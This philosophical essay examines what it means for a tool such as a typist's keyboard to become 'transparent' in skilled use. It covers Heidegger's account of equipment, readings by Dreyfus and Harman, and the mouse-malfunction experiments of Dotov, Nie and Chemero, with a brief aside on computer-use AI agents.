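# Transparency of Skilled Tool Use and the Typist's Keyboard

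## What it means for a tool to become transparent

Phenomenologists call a tool transparent when the person using it attends to the work and not to the tool. A beginner typing "we" looks down, hunts for the W, presses it with one finger, looks up to check the screen, and looks down again for the E. A fluent typist presses the same keys in the same order but thinks only of the sentence and hardly notices the keyboard.

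Phenomenology is the branch of philosophy that describes experience from the first-person point of view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it primarily descriptive and largely independent of causal explanation. A phenomenologist describes what hammering is like for the carpenter, without explaining how nerves and muscles make it possible. Many recent philosophers of mind use the word more narrowly, for sensory qualities such as the look of red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenology* entry contrasts this with the older tradition, whose members also wanted to describe the significance of events, other people and tools in a person's life.

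Tools interested phenomenologists because they didn't fit well with a picture that many philosophers had inherited from Descartes, in which a mind faces a world of objects. A carpenter's hammer is somewhere in the carpenter's experience, yet the carpenter is neither looking at it nor thinking about it. Tools are also hard to study by the phenomenologist's method, because describing an unnoticed hammer requires noticing it, and then it is no longer unnoticed. Phenomenologists usually get around this by describing a type of experience they have often had instead of the one they are having now. But then they are relying on memories of times when, on their own theory, they weren't paying attention to the tool, which is a good reason to want experiments as well.

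Most later accounts start from *Being and Time* (1927), by the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976). He thought that people mostly encounter things as usable for some task, but that philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* entry explains, tend to start from objects with properties. He called the way people encounter equipment in trouble-free use readiness-to-hand. He held that equipment must "withdraw" to be encountered this way, so that the shoemaker is concerned with the shoe rather than the tools.

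Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1908–1961), a French philosopher, approached tools through his account of the body. His *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) argues that a person's body is not just another object for the mind to steer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty* entry summarizes this as the claim that we are our bodies. For a skilled user, a tool can become part of the body rather than an object, as a cane does for a blind person. Merleau-Ponty drew freely on the psychology and neurology of his day, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty* entry, so his claims about tools are fairly close to ones an experimenter could test.

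In *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler credits both of them with essentially the same account, that a tool disappears from the user's conscious experience when it is used skillfully and without problems. This is a fair description of what happens to attention, but a thing can escape someone's attention without becoming part of that person, and Merleau-Ponty's cane seems to do both.

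### Four senses of the word

At least four separate claims travel under the word "transparent", and different evidence bears on each.

| Sense | What it means | What would count as evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unattended | The user does not notice the tool during use | What the user reports noticing, and how readily the user detects a change in the tool |
| Unreportable | The user cannot state the tool's details | Questions about those details, away from the task |
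| Incorporated | The user feels the tool as part of the body, or the user's nervous system treats it as one | Ratings of ownership, or shifts in how long the arm seems and how far it seems to reach |
| Not separately decided | The user does not choose the tool's single movements one by one | The timing of the movements, and what happens when one of them goes wrong |

A driver can stop noticing a rented car without incorporating it. Half an hour from the airport, an experienced driver talking with a passenger no longer notices the wheel or the pedals. Yet the driver doesn't feel that the front bumper is part of their body, and may well misjudge the car's width at the first tight parking space. *The Embodiment of Objects* (Schettler, Raja and Anderson, 2019), a review of experiments on how people come to treat things as parts of themselves, gives the example of forks, which people use all their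 lives without their sense of body ownership extending to them.

Incorporation does not require inattention either. Someone digging a splinter out of their thumb stares hard at the thumb but still experiences it as their own. The rubber hand illusion, which Schettler and colleagues describe at length, is a laboratory version with an object that is not a body part. The participant's real hand lies behind a screen while the participant looks straight at a rubber one throughout, and an experimenter strokes both with paintbrushes. After ten to fifteen seconds, participants agree more strongly that the rubber hand feels like their own when the strokes are synchronized than when they are not.

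These examples mostly concern felt ownership. A tool can also be "incorporated" in a sense that involves no feeling, by entering the body schema. This schema is the working sense of where one's body is and what it can reach, and it guides movement without the person thinking about it. A tool could alter the schema without feeling like part of the body. So a person who denies that the fork belongs to their body hasn't settled whether it has entered their body schema.

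Attending to a tool is also different from being able to report on it. A driver who changes down for a bend without noticing the gear lever can still say, if a passenger asks, where second gear is. Threading a needle takes close attention to the needle, yet few people could say afterwards which way they rolled the thread or what the other hand was doing.

If skilled users cannot report a detail of their tool, it does not necessarily follow that practice pushed the knowledge out of awareness. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) describes research in which skilled typists could not identify the positions of many keys. The same researchers found that novice typists do not appear to learn the key locations in the first place, so the skilled typists may have had little explicit knowledge to lose.

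In the last sense, a tool is transparent when its user doesn't decide on each action separately. This is different from not noticing the tool. Someone copying a router's serial number into a web form has to read and choose each character in turn, because none follows from the one before, but can pay as little attention to the keys as in the middle of a fluent sentence. A cook trying out a newly sharpened knife watches the blade closely but still doesn't choose each cut.

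One could object that the person with the router chooses characters, and that nobody in this story chooses a keypress, let alone a movement of the right index finger to the top row. The objection has some force, and it means that we have to consider what each decision is about as well as how many there are. Choosing "7" is a decision about the form that the typist is filling in, whereas choosing the key below F7 is a decision about the keyboard, and it is hard to see how someone could make it without attending to the keyboard at least a little.

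### How far a tool drops out

Philosophers disagree about how completely a tool disappears from experience when its user isn't attending to it. Wheeler's carpenter is aware of the hammering in an indeterminate way and lacks only conscious recognition of the hammer as an object. Hubert Dreyfus, an American interpreter of Heidegger, goes further in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saying that a person coping at their best does not experience a door at all, only the possibility of going out.

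The weaker claim, that the tool stays at the margin of awareness, is easier to defend than the claim that it disappears completely. Edmund Husserl, who launched phenomenology as a movement, had already stressed that people are vaguely aware of things at the margin of attention, and a hammer could easily be one of them. A carpenter also tends to notice quickly when the hammer's head works loose, which would be odd if the carpenter had been registering nothing about the hammer. This does not refute Dreyfus, since a nervous system may register a change without the person experiencing it, but it does mean that the claim of total disappearance needs more evidence than the carpenter's own report.

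Transparency also depends on who is using the tool. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart treat it as a relation between a technology and a user that comes in degrees and varies with skill. In their example, an unfamiliar or unresponsive word-processing interface can stop a writer from finishing a thought. Similarly, a fluent typist used to a British keyboard has to hunt for the W on a French one, where it is in the bottom row. Smaller disturbances may hardly be noticed. Wheeler describes a driver who adjusts almost effortlessly to a mildly underperforming clutch.

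### From unnoticed to part of the user

Inattention to a tool may not be a reliable sign that the brain has incorporated it. Andrada and colleagues write that a tool's disappearance from the user's experience is, roughly, the indicator that the brain has come to represent it as part of the body. The example of the rented car makes this doubtful as a general rule, and some experimental evidence suggests that skill, control and incorporation need not arrive together.

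Jahanian Najafabadi and Hommel (2026), in *Age-related differences in embodying a tool under visual deprivation*, blindfolded 43 adults and gave them a 120-centimetre cane for two separate tasks, searching a tabletop for a wooden block and finding their way around an empty room. In both tasks, the participants rated their control over the cane higher than their sense that it belonged to their body, which shows that a feeling of control can come without a strong feeling of ownership. None of them had used a cane before, and no training session lasted more than 20 minutes, so the result is limited evidence about people who have relied on one for years.

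Long practice does not guarantee incorporation. *Expert Tool Users Show Increased Differentiation between Visual Representations of Hands and Tools* used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through blood flow, to compare novices with people who had extensive experience with a litter-picking tool. The experts' visual representations of hand and tool were more distinct than the novices', although they should have been more alike if practice had merged the two. Because this evidence is about vision, it leaves open whether the parts of the brain that plan movement had incorporated the tool.

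A parallel argument concerns the mind instead of the body. Some philosophers hold that a notebook or a phone can become a working part of its owner's mind, and several of them say it must be transparent to do so. Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022), in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*, reply that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient. One of their reasons is that scientists in every field have to work out which parts belong to a mechanism, and in a field like astrophysics it would make no sense to ask whether a part is transparent to anyone. If they are right, the carpenter's inattention to the hammer doesn't show whether the hammer is part of the carpenter's mind.

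### Seeing through and seeing into

"Transparent" also has a nearly opposite meaning. People who call for transparent AI want to be able to inspect a system to learn what data its developers trained it on, how it reaches a decision, and how it affects the people who depend on it. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission listed transparency in this sense among seven key requirements for AI. Andrada and colleagues distinguish the two meanings as seeing through a technology and seeing into it.

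Understanding how a tool works and seeing through it in use are independent. A typist may have no idea how a keypress produces a letter and still never notice the keys, while a technician examining an open keyboard may understand it completely and be looking at nothing else. Only seeing through the tool is relevant to the carpenter and the typist. Likewise, being able to inspect all of an AI system's workings would not determine how the system relates to the tools it uses.

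### Effectors

An effector is whatever an agent acts with. Physiologists often reserve the word for parts of the body, but researchers who study tools have reason to use it more broadly. Schettler and colleagues report one definition in which a tool counts as embodied when the motor system treats the tool's properties as properties of the effector while planning a movement. Used broadly, "effector" covers a hand, a stick, a key and the cursor on a screen.

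Effectors often work in chains. A finger moves a mouse, the mouse moves a cursor, and the cursor presses an on-screen button. A person can notice one link while the rest stay out of mind. The London typist at the French keyboard has trouble with the keys but may give no thought to the fingers, while someone typing with a cut fingertip may notice the finger and not the keys. A claim about transparency should therefore specify which effector is supposed to be transparent, and in which of the four senses.

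The broad definition also covers agents without hands. A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer by reading its screen and issuing explicit commands to click, enter text or press keys. A command for a single key press is an explicit decision in the sense that it represents that key press before it happens. A fluent typist does not seem to make such a decision for each letter of a sentence.

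Whether a keyboard can be transparent to an agent that decides on every keystroke depends on what "transparent" means. If it means "not separately decided", the keyboard cannot be transparent, by definition. If it means "unattended", the example of the person copying the serial number suggests that it can be, at least for people choosing characters. It is harder to say whether a keyboard could be unattended for an AI agent, because the agent would have to attend to some things and not to others while it works.

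## Heidegger on equipment that withdraws in use

A few pages into section 15 of *Being and Time*, after discussing what a tool is at some length, Heidegger says that a tool must withdraw. He uses the remark as a step in an argument about what kind of thing equipment is. It is also partly about attention, which is how people who meet it on its own usually read it. His readers disagree about whether the point about equipment or the point about attention matters more.

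Heidegger starts his description of everyday life from what people are doing, and he calls the things they do it with equipment. The German word, *Zeug*, is mostly a collective noun, and his translators compare it to "gear". He thinks it is a mistake to start from objects that have a size, a weight and a material, because a person opening a door doesn't start from such an object but simply uses the latch. Nor does he think it helps to say that people meet a bare object first and then attach a value to it, since he finds it unclear what the attaching would consist in.

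### From the hammer to the keyboard

For Heidegger, equipment is always "in order to" do something. A list of a keyboard's measurements and materials, however long, would leave out that people enter text with it, and someone who had only the list wouldn't know what a keyboard was. In *Being-in-the-World*, Dreyfus (1991) makes a similar point about chairs, which come in so many shapes, including bean-bags, that no physical description fits them all. Adding a function to the description doesn't quite work either, because "a portable seat for one" also describes a bicycle seat.

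Dreyfus says this leaves out how a chair fits in with tables and with the rest of what people do. Heidegger goes further and writes that, strictly speaking, there is no such thing as "an" equipment. His example is a writing desk, where the ink-stand, pen, paper and blotting pad belong with the table and the lamp, and eventually with the windows, the doors and the room. He calls these connections references or assignments, and the whole they form a referential totality. A keyboard similarly needs a computer, a screen, a table at about the right height, and someone with something to write. Heidegger also thinks that the whole comes first. A person who comes in to answer some letters encounters a room to work in, not a space between four walls, and encounters the single items as parts of that room.

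The references extend well beyond the desk. Shoes refer to leather, leather to hides, and hides to animals that someone raised. Shoes also refer to whoever will wear them. A craftsman cuts the work to fit one customer, while goods made by the dozen, Heidegger says, still refer to a wearer, but an average one. Most keyboards are like factory-made shoes. The manufacturer spaced the keys for an average adult hand and arranged the letters for the typists of one country, so a British typist in France will find some letters in unfamiliar places.

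Heidegger claims that people learn what a hammer is better by hammering than by looking at it. Hammering reveals the hammer's readiness-to-hand. He contrasts this with presence-at-hand, the way people encounter something when they regard it as an object with properties, as a customer in a shop might when counting the keys on a boxed keyboard. The customer could not learn how the keyboard types just by looking at it. According to Dreyfus, Heidegger would accept that most of us know what a plough is without ever having ploughed, but only as a second-hand understanding that depends on somebody actually using ploughs.

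Heidegger says that a tool must withdraw in use. He holds that everyday concern rests on the work, which is whatever the person is trying to produce. A tenant typing a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler is concerned with the letter, and perhaps with sounding firm without being rude, and not with the keyboard. The letter is itself a kind of equipment, since it is for reading as a shoe is for wearing, and it connects the keyboard with the landlord and the boiler. If the tenant stopped to study the keyboard, the object would be unchanged, but for the moment the tenant would not be encountering it as something to write with.

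Of the four senses of transparency, only "unattended" fits this claim. In section 15, Heidegger does not say that the tool becomes part of the body, and he says little about the hand that holds the hammer. He also does not say that the carpenter strikes without deciding on each blow. A carpenter working near the edge of a thin board may consider each blow carefully, and the hammer can stay withdrawn as long as the carpenter is thinking about the nail and the board.

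Heidegger also hedges by saying that the tool must withdraw "as it were" to be ready-to-hand "quite authentically", which leaves room for cases in between. He adds that the references remain discoverable in varying degrees of explicitness. This fits the view of Andrada and colleagues that transparency comes in degrees.

### Circumspection

Heidegger writes that using equipment "has its own kind of sight", which he calls circumspection, so a carpenter absorbed in the work is not on autopilot. The German word, *Umsicht*, ordinarily suggests looking around before deciding what to do, and his translators point out that the prefix *um* can mean either "around" or "in order to". Circumspection is a way of looking around with a task in view. It guides the hand and takes in the whole arrangement of equipment without singling out any one item for attention.

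Dreyfus quotes a more everyday example from Heidegger's lecture course *The Basic Problems of Phenomenology*, also from 1927. People entering a lecture room do not apprehend the seats or the doorknob, yet they go past the seats and avoid them. Heidegger calls the things in the room "unthought", by which he means only that nobody has singled them out for deliberate thinking. The tenant's desk is unthought in the same way. As the letter gets longer, the tenant may push a mug away from one elbow and pull the keyboard back when it slides towards the screen. The tenant has to be conscious to do these things, but might not remember them afterwards.

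Using one's hands is also not enough to make equipment withdraw. Heidegger counts theoretical observation as a kind of concern too, one that follows a method instead of circumspection. A keyboard tester who presses each key a thousand times and records the force is working on the keyboard and attends to it throughout, while the force gauge withdraws.

### Dreyfus and the word "transparent"

Many English-speaking readers know this argument through Dreyfus, whose commentary grew out of notes on his Berkeley lectures from 1968. Maggini (2014), in *On the Status of Technology in Heidegger's "Being and Time"*, calls Dreyfus's reading the most influential realist account of Heidegger on tools.

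The use of "transparent" to describe equipment that withdraws in use is Dreyfus's, not Heidegger's. Heidegger does use the German word for transparent, *durchsichtig*, but Dreyfus notes in his preface that Heidegger always means "clear" by it, and translates it that way because readers might take "transparent" to mean invisible. Some sixty pages later, in a passage headed "The Transparency of Equipment", Dreyfus himself uses the word to mean something close to invisible. Where Heidegger writes that the whole workshop was "constantly sighted beforehand in circumspection", Dreyfus inserts a gloss about "our transparent everyday coping". Dreyfus's term suggests that the user sees nothing, whereas Heidegger's "circumspection" is a kind of seeing.

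Dreyfus's main illustration is the blind man's cane, which he takes from other philosophers. When someone hands the man a cane and asks about it, he hefts it and says it is light, smooth and about three feet long. Once he is walking with it, he stops noticing the cane and is aware only of the curb or, if all is going well, only of what he is discussing with a friend. Dreyfus says that when we use equipment, we are not aware of it as having any characteristics at all. He also describes skilled coping as awareness without self-awareness, and quotes a rock climber who reports being too involved in climbing to feel separate from it.

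Heidegger's text partly supports Dreyfus's claim that people are aware of no characteristics of a tool while using it. In section 16 Heidegger says that people make use of things "without noticing them explicitly", and that they do not observe the references either. But he also says that people encounter the hammer most openly while hammering, and that hammering uncovers its specific manipulability, or roughly how it handles. It is hard to see how someone could encounter this without being aware of any of the hammer's characteristics. In another passage, which Dreyfus quotes, Heidegger says that familiar things are accessible in their "unobtrusive presence". This suggests that the hammer is at the margin of awareness rather than absent from it. Dreyfus could reply that he means only *determinate* characteristics, as he does say of the hammer and the nail. If so, his view is close to Heidegger's,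 and his general claim is merely overstated.

He is more careful about the idea that coping is mechanical. He lists five differences between everyday human activity and the behaviour of a robot or an insect. One is that circumspection is a form of awareness. Another is that people adapt, and one of his examples is typing, which looks like pure reflex. He says an expert's fingers don't return to the middle row after each letter but reach for the next one from wherever they are. People are also startled when something goes wrong, which he thinks never happens to a mechanism.

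Dreyfus needs these distinctions because he also calls everyday coping "mindless", though he puts the word in quotation marks. Whether experts act without thinking is a separate dispute, and section 15 doesn't settle it. Heidegger says that the shoemaker's concern is not with the tools, but the shoemaker could still be thinking hard about the shoe.

### Harman on the thing itself

Graham Harman, a founder of object-oriented ontology, thinks that withdrawal has little to do with human attention. Maggini quotes his shortest statement of the position: "a tool is not 'used'; it is." In *The Road to Objects*, Harman disputes the common view that Heidegger is contrasting the use of things with theories about them. He argues that sitting in a chair gets a person no closer to it than thinking about it does, because there is more to the chair than either relation brings out. He extends this to friends,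 kidneys, and rain on a tin roof, which in his view never makes intimate contact with the reality of the tin. Smith (2004), reviewing Harman's 2002 book *Tool-Being*, summarizes its thesis as the claim that the tool analysis applies to all beings and not only to things that humans produce.

Some of Heidegger's text supports Harman. Heidegger says that readiness-to-hand defines entities as they are "in themselves", and denies that it is merely a way of taking things, as if people gave neutral objects a "subjective colouring". So it would be a mistake to treat withdrawal as only a psychological fact about the carpenter.

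Heidegger thinks that using a thing brings us closer to the thing itself. Dreyfus points out that philosophers had usually argued the reverse. The same object can be a hammer to one person and a doorstop to another, so it seems that in itself it must be neither. Husserl made this objection in an unpublished note that he called "This is against Heidegger". Dreyfus answers for Heidegger that we cannot make sense of equipment as a neutral substance with people's purposes added on, and that equipment in use is already equipment as it is in itself. Harman puts the thing itself beyond both use and theory, which is difficult to reconcile with Heidegger's claim that our relation to the hammer becomes more "primordial" the less we stare at it and the more we use it.

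The referential whole is a bigger obstacle for Harman. He needs individual objects that withdraw from all their relations, but Heidegger says that there is no such thing as "an" equipment. Harman admits that he is pushing Heidegger beyond what Heidegger wanted to say. He argues that hammers break in different ways from drills, so the world must have consisted of separate things all along.

Wolfendale (2012), in *The Noumenon's New Clothes*, replies that Harman first explains a tool's hidden being by its role in a system and then removes the system without explaining what is left. For example, Harman says that holding up a heavy appliance is not a frozen lake's true being, but Wolfendale complains that he never makes clear what is. Wolfendale also thinks that the surprises we get from broken tools prove less than Harman supposes. A hammer that shatters unexpectedly shows that its owner didn't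 know everything about it, but not that the owner had never encountered the real hammer. Answering a later book by Wolfendale in *Skirmishes*, Harman says that he was criticizing Heidegger for treating tools as a single global system. That is a fair defence of Harman's own theory, but in making it he concedes that Heidegger held a different one.

Harman's metaphysical concept of withdrawal cannot distinguish a beginner from a fluent typist, because on his view a keyboard withdraws from both of them, and also from the table it rests on. The two typists differ in how much they notice the keys, and we need another term for that difference.

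### The typewriter

Heidegger criticizes the typewriter in his *Parmenides* lectures (1942–43). He says that only a being with language can have a hand, that the written word is properly handwriting, and that the typewriter tears writing away from the hand. He complains that the machine hides the writer's character and "makes everyone look the same". He also thinks it degrades the word to a means of communication, and remarks that people have come to find handwritten letters a nuisance because they slow down reading. The only proper use he allows the typewriter is copying out something already written.

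Heidegger relied on this exception himself. His brother Fritz typed up his manuscripts in the evenings with four carbon copies, according to Polt's *Heidegger's Typewriter* (2022). In an online auction, Polt bought a 1932 portable typewriter with "M. Heidegger" scratched into the back of the paper table. He concludes that Heidegger had owned it, probably for his assistant to use.

The philosopher Don Ihde, whom Polt quotes, thinks Heidegger obviously never learned to type. Ihde says that a skilled typist's words flow through the keyboard onto the page, and that Heidegger has forgotten the pen also had to become transparent before anyone could write fluently with it. If Ihde is right, the lectures conflict with the hammer analysis, because Heidegger would be judging the typewriter by looking at it rather than using it. Polt replies that Heidegger knew typing could be swift and easy, and objected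 to it partly for that reason.

The lectures support Polt's reading. Heidegger calls the typewriter a "signless cloud" and says that its relation to writing is so everyday that it goes unnoticed. He can hardly, therefore, be complaining that it keeps catching the typist's attention. Practice would not remove the faults he lists either. An excellent typist's page looks even more like everyone else's than a poor typist's does, because it has fewer mistakes to distinguish it.

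Derrida, in *Heidegger's Hand (Geschlecht II)*, argues that Heidegger devalues writing in general as a destruction of speech, which the typewriter only makes worse. If so, the pen is already part of that destruction for Heidegger, however little the writer notices it. Derrida and Ihde also object that typists use their hands, usually both. Polt accepts this but defends the narrower claim that a handwritten page records the writer's muscle movements, while a typed page shows almost none of them. This difference in what the reader receives would remain even if the pen and the keyboard were equally transparent to the writer.

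The lectures are compatible with the claim that a typist's keyboard can withdraw, but they are in tension with Heidegger's confidence that people understand equipment by using it. In *Being and Time*, people find out what a hammer is by using it without staring at it. In the lectures, people use typewriters every day without noticing them, and so fail to see how typewriters are changing writing. Both could be true, because knowing what the keys are for is different from knowing how typing has changed writing. But to learn the second, a typist would have to stop typing and think about the typewriter.

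Heidegger might answer that hammers are different, since he classes the typewriter as something between a tool and a machine. But he doesn't explain why that should matter here, and Polt cites a 1930 remark in which Heidegger counted the typewriter, without complaint, as equipment for writing.

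## What changes when a tool fails

A typist who hardly notices the keyboard will notice it quickly if the E key stops working. Heidegger discusses such failures in section 16 of *Being and Time*, straight after his remarks on withdrawal, because they make people aware of equipment they were using without noticing. Failures are also convenient for experimenters, because it is hard to measure how little attention someone gives a working tool but fairly easy to break the tool for a few seconds and see what changes.

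### Unusable, missing or in the way

Heidegger says that equipment can become unready-to-hand by being unusable, missing or in the way. The tenant writing to the landlord about the boiler could run into all three in one evening.

If the E key stops working while the tenant is typing a letter, the keyboard becomes unusable for the task, and Heidegger calls it conspicuous. If a flatmate has borrowed the keyboard, the tenant is left with a computer, a screen and a half-written letter, and can do nothing with any of them. Heidegger calls this obtrusiveness, though he oddly applies the word to the things that are still there and not to the missing one. The more urgently the tenant needs the keyboard, the more everything else on the desk looks useless.

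Later the keyboard is back and working, and the tenant has printed the letter and wants to sign it, but the keyboard takes up the only clear space on the desk. Heidegger calls equipment obstinate when it stands in the way like this and people have to deal with it before they can continue what they were doing.

Heidegger distinguishes unreadiness-to-hand from presence-at-hand, although he thinks some presence-at-hand shows through in all of these cases. The tenant with the dead key presses it harder, blows under it, and finally pastes in an E from an old document. These actions make sense only for someone who still takes the key to be for typing an E. Heidegger therefore says that damaged equipment is "still not just a Thing", and that its presence-at-hand recedes again once somebody repairs it. To encounter the keyboard as present-at-hand, the tenant would have to stop thinking about the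 letter and look at the keyboard as the customer in the shop did.

The two modes therefore differ in how a person is dealing with the tool, and this doesn't depend in any simple way on how badly the tool has failed. Someone hunting for a new battery still treats a dead keyboard as equipment, and even a keyboard in perfect order can be present-at-hand to someone weighing it for the post. Of the tenant's troubles, the missing keyboard comes closest to pure presence-at-hand. According to a note by Heidegger's translators, we encounter the remaining articles as "just present-at-hand and no more" only when something is missing.

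### The herding game

Nobody seems to have tested this in a laboratory before 2010. Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, searched a large psychology database and found no laboratory work on Heidegger. They then ran two experiments with a computer mouse, which their participants already knew how to use.

The participants played a simple game in which a pointer, controlled by the mouse, repelled a dot. They had to keep the dot inside a small grey circle in the middle of a pen. To push the dot to the left, a player had to bring the pointer round to its right, much as a sheepdog gets behind a sheep. Nie, Dotov and Chemero (2011), in *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*, give the rule that moved the dot:

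tₙ₊₁ = tₙ + a(tₙ − pₙ₊₁) + bη

Here t is the position of the dot, p is the position of the pointer, a and b are constants that the experimenters chose, and η is a random nudge. The program applied the rule about thirty times a second. Because the dot moved faster the further it was from the pointer, small errors grew, as they do for someone balancing a pole on a fingertip. Because of the random nudge, players could never trap the dot and relax.

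Around the middle of each one-minute trial, the mouse malfunctioned for a few seconds. The pointer still roughly followed the hand, but it jumped about near where it should have been. Dotov and colleagues had adjusted the fault in pilot trials to make the game difficult but still playable, because they wanted the mouse to be unready-to-hand rather than useless. Throughout the trial, the players also had to count backwards aloud in threes.

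In the movement experiment, six students played six trials each, with a three-second fault, while a motion tracker followed a marker on the ring finger of their mouse hand. In the counting experiment, thirteen people played one trial each, with a six-second fault, and the researchers used recordings to count the numbers each person spoke in every six-second block. They analysed nine of the thirteen, excluding two who had let the dot escape from the playing area and two who had stopped counting during the fault and forgotten to start again.

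### Detrended fluctuation analysis

In the movement experiment, the researchers examined whether small variations in the hand's movement were related to earlier ones. Meacham and Prado Casanova (2018), in *The Over-Extended Mind?*, illustrate the idea with an example from Chemero. A person's strides on a level path look much the same but vary slightly, and how the person walked twenty paces ago affects the next pace. A series whose variations depend on much earlier ones in this way has long-range correlations.

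Dotov and colleagues looked for them in the side-to-side acceleration of the hand, since a player has to push the mouse to change its course. They used detrended fluctuation analysis, which works as follows:

1. Add up the accelerations one after another to get a running total, y(k), with N values.
2. Cut the running total into blocks of n values each.
3. Fit a straight line, yₙ(k), to each block and subtract it, so that slow drifts do not count as fluctuations.
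4. Square what remains, take the average, and take the square root: F(n) = √[(1/N) Σ (y(k) − yₙ(k))²].
5. Repeat this for blocks of other lengths and plot the logarithm of F(n) against the logarithm of n. If the points lie on a straight line, then F(n) is proportional to n^α, and the slope of the line is the exponent α.

An exponent of 0.5 means that the accelerations are unrelated, like a series of coin tosses, a pattern called white noise. Random pushes to the left and right partly cancel out, so making the blocks four times as long only doubles F(n). With an exponent of 1, making the blocks four times as long makes F(n) four times as large, because a push in one direction tends to go with more pushes in that direction over a wide range of timescales. This is pink noise, or 1/f noise, in which fluctuations half as fast have twice the power. Values between 0.5 and 1 indicate similar correlations,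 while values below 0.5 indicate that increases tend to be followed by decreases.

Before the fault, the average exponent was clearly above 0.5. It fell significantly while the mouse was malfunctioning, to a level barely distinguishable from white noise, and then went back up. The exponents before and after the fault did not differ significantly. In the other experiment, counting slowed during the fault and recovered afterwards. Nie and colleagues describe the average rate in the block containing the fault as close to zero.

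### Attention to the mouse or to the game

Dotov and colleagues argue that the players had been seeing through the mouse to the game, and that the fault gave them something new to attend to, which left less attention for counting. The slower counting does show that their attention shifted, but not that it shifted to the mouse, and the researchers acknowledge that they tested this only implicitly.

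Conscious Entities' blog post *vindicated heidegger and the extended mind* (2010), published the same month as the experiments, objected that people pay more attention to any task that suddenly becomes harder, whether or not Heidegger was right about tools. Dotov and colleagues had tried to answer this objection in advance. They argued that because the game was simple and the players recovered quickly, it was not too taxing even during the fault. But a year later the same three researchers, writing as Nie and colleagues, reported that many participants had found the two tasks together "rather taxing". The 2010 paper also says that the players who stopped counting altogether shifted their attention to the herding task, whereas the hypothesis requires a shift to the mouse.

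A fairly simple way to separate these explanations would be to leave the mouse working normally and make the dot harder to herd for six seconds. If players' counting slowed just as much, we could conclude little about tools in particular from the original result. Neither of the 2010 experiments included a condition like this.

A later study, *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand* (Dotov, Nie and colleagues, 2017), provides better evidence. It used a similar game with a stronger fault and also tested what people remembered. During the fault, participants steered worse but were better at recalling features irrelevant to the task. A second experiment replicated both results. The better recall suggests that the fault didn't simply overload people, since overload should have made them take in less of what didn't matter to the game. The results fit an earlier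 description in *Breaking the perception-action cycle* (Dotov and Chemero, 2014) of a "more cognitive attitude" that emerges when a tool stops making sense to its user.

There are other explanations for the better recall. For example, a player who loses control of the pointer may stop steering for a moment and have time to look around. Remembering an irrelevant feature is also not the same as noticing the mouse. Still, the recall measure matches Heidegger's idea more closely than the counting measure does, because someone who notices features irrelevant to the task is at least partly regarding things apart from their use.

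Dotov and colleagues conclude from the 2017 study that the mouse had become present-at-hand, and not just unready-to-hand. They had already suggested in the 2010 paper that a total breakdown, with the pointer not responding to the mouse at all, would have this effect. Heidegger might not agree, because a player who is still shaking the mouse to get the pointer back is treating it as equipment, even if it no longer works. The improved recall supports their conclusion better than the severity of the fault does.

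Accounts of whether the failure is stressful also conflict. Meacham and Prado Casanova report that breathing rate, heart rate and the skin's electrical response all rose when the movement pattern changed. Dotov and colleagues themselves concluded in 2017 that the transition does not necessarily produce a stress response. If they are right, people can start noticing a failed tool without being alarmed by it, which seems plausible.

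### Whether 1/f noise shows a single system

The movement experiment was meant to support a more ambitious claim, that the player and the mouse had formed one system. The argument relies on a distinction between two ways parts can work together. Researchers call an arrangement component-dominant when it works like an assembly line, where each worker has a fixed job and passes the result on, so an observer can say what each contributed. They call it interaction-dominant when the parts keep adjusting to each other, as two people do when carrying a sofa down a narrow staircase. It soon becomes impossible to say which of them is responsible for a given wobble.

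Some psychologists hold that 1/f noise is a sign of interaction-dominance. Dotov and colleagues so infer that the working mouse and the player's body were part of one interaction-dominant system, and that the mouse partly dropped out of that system when it malfunctioned. They take this as evidence for extended cognition, the view that a person's cognitive system sometimes includes things outside the body.

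The weak point is inferring the type of system from the noise. Nie and colleagues concede that component-dominant systems can also produce 1/f-like noise. Adding several independent processes, some fast and some slow, can produce a very similar series. Nie and colleagues also mention that an arm's mass alone produces positive correlations over short intervals, with or without a mouse. Detrended fluctuation analysis will return an exponent even if the points on the plot do not lie on a line. Dotov and colleagues calculated their exponents from stretches of only five seconds, which is a short time for establishing long memory.

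The fault itself could also explain the drop. The experimenters made the pointer jump by adding random numbers to its position, so the players were responding to something close to white noise. Some of that randomness could have carried over into their hand movements. If so, the movements would have become less correlated during the fault whether or not the player and the mouse had ever formed a single system.

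The correlations also weakened without disappearing, which is awkward because the researchers had hoped for a categorical difference between the working mouse and the faulty one. They reply that Heidegger treats unreadiness-to-hand as a deficient form of readiness-to-hand, so a partial loss is about what one should expect. This is a reasonable reading of Heidegger, but they would presumably have counted a complete loss as support too. The drop may also be partial simply because a five-second stretch that covers a three-second fault includes two seconds of ordinary play. Meacham and Prado Casanova, who defend the inference while granting that it is controversial, go further than the data when they write that there is no pink noise once the mouse malfunctions.

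Nie and colleagues tried to strengthen the case by reanalysing the movement data for multifractality. A single exponent describes a series adequately only if its small and large fluctuations grow with timescale in the same way. A multifractal series needs a range of exponents, and they consider a wide range a more reliable sign of interaction-dominance than 1/f noise. The average spread of the exponents was .236 before the fault, .202 in the section containing it, and .199 afterwards, when the mouse was working again. They had predicted the drop but not that it would persist, which they suggest could be because the fault was so taxing. Judged by the spread, the mouse had still not been reintegrated with its user when the original exponent was back to normal, so at least one of these measures must be a poor guide to whether a tool is ready-to-hand.

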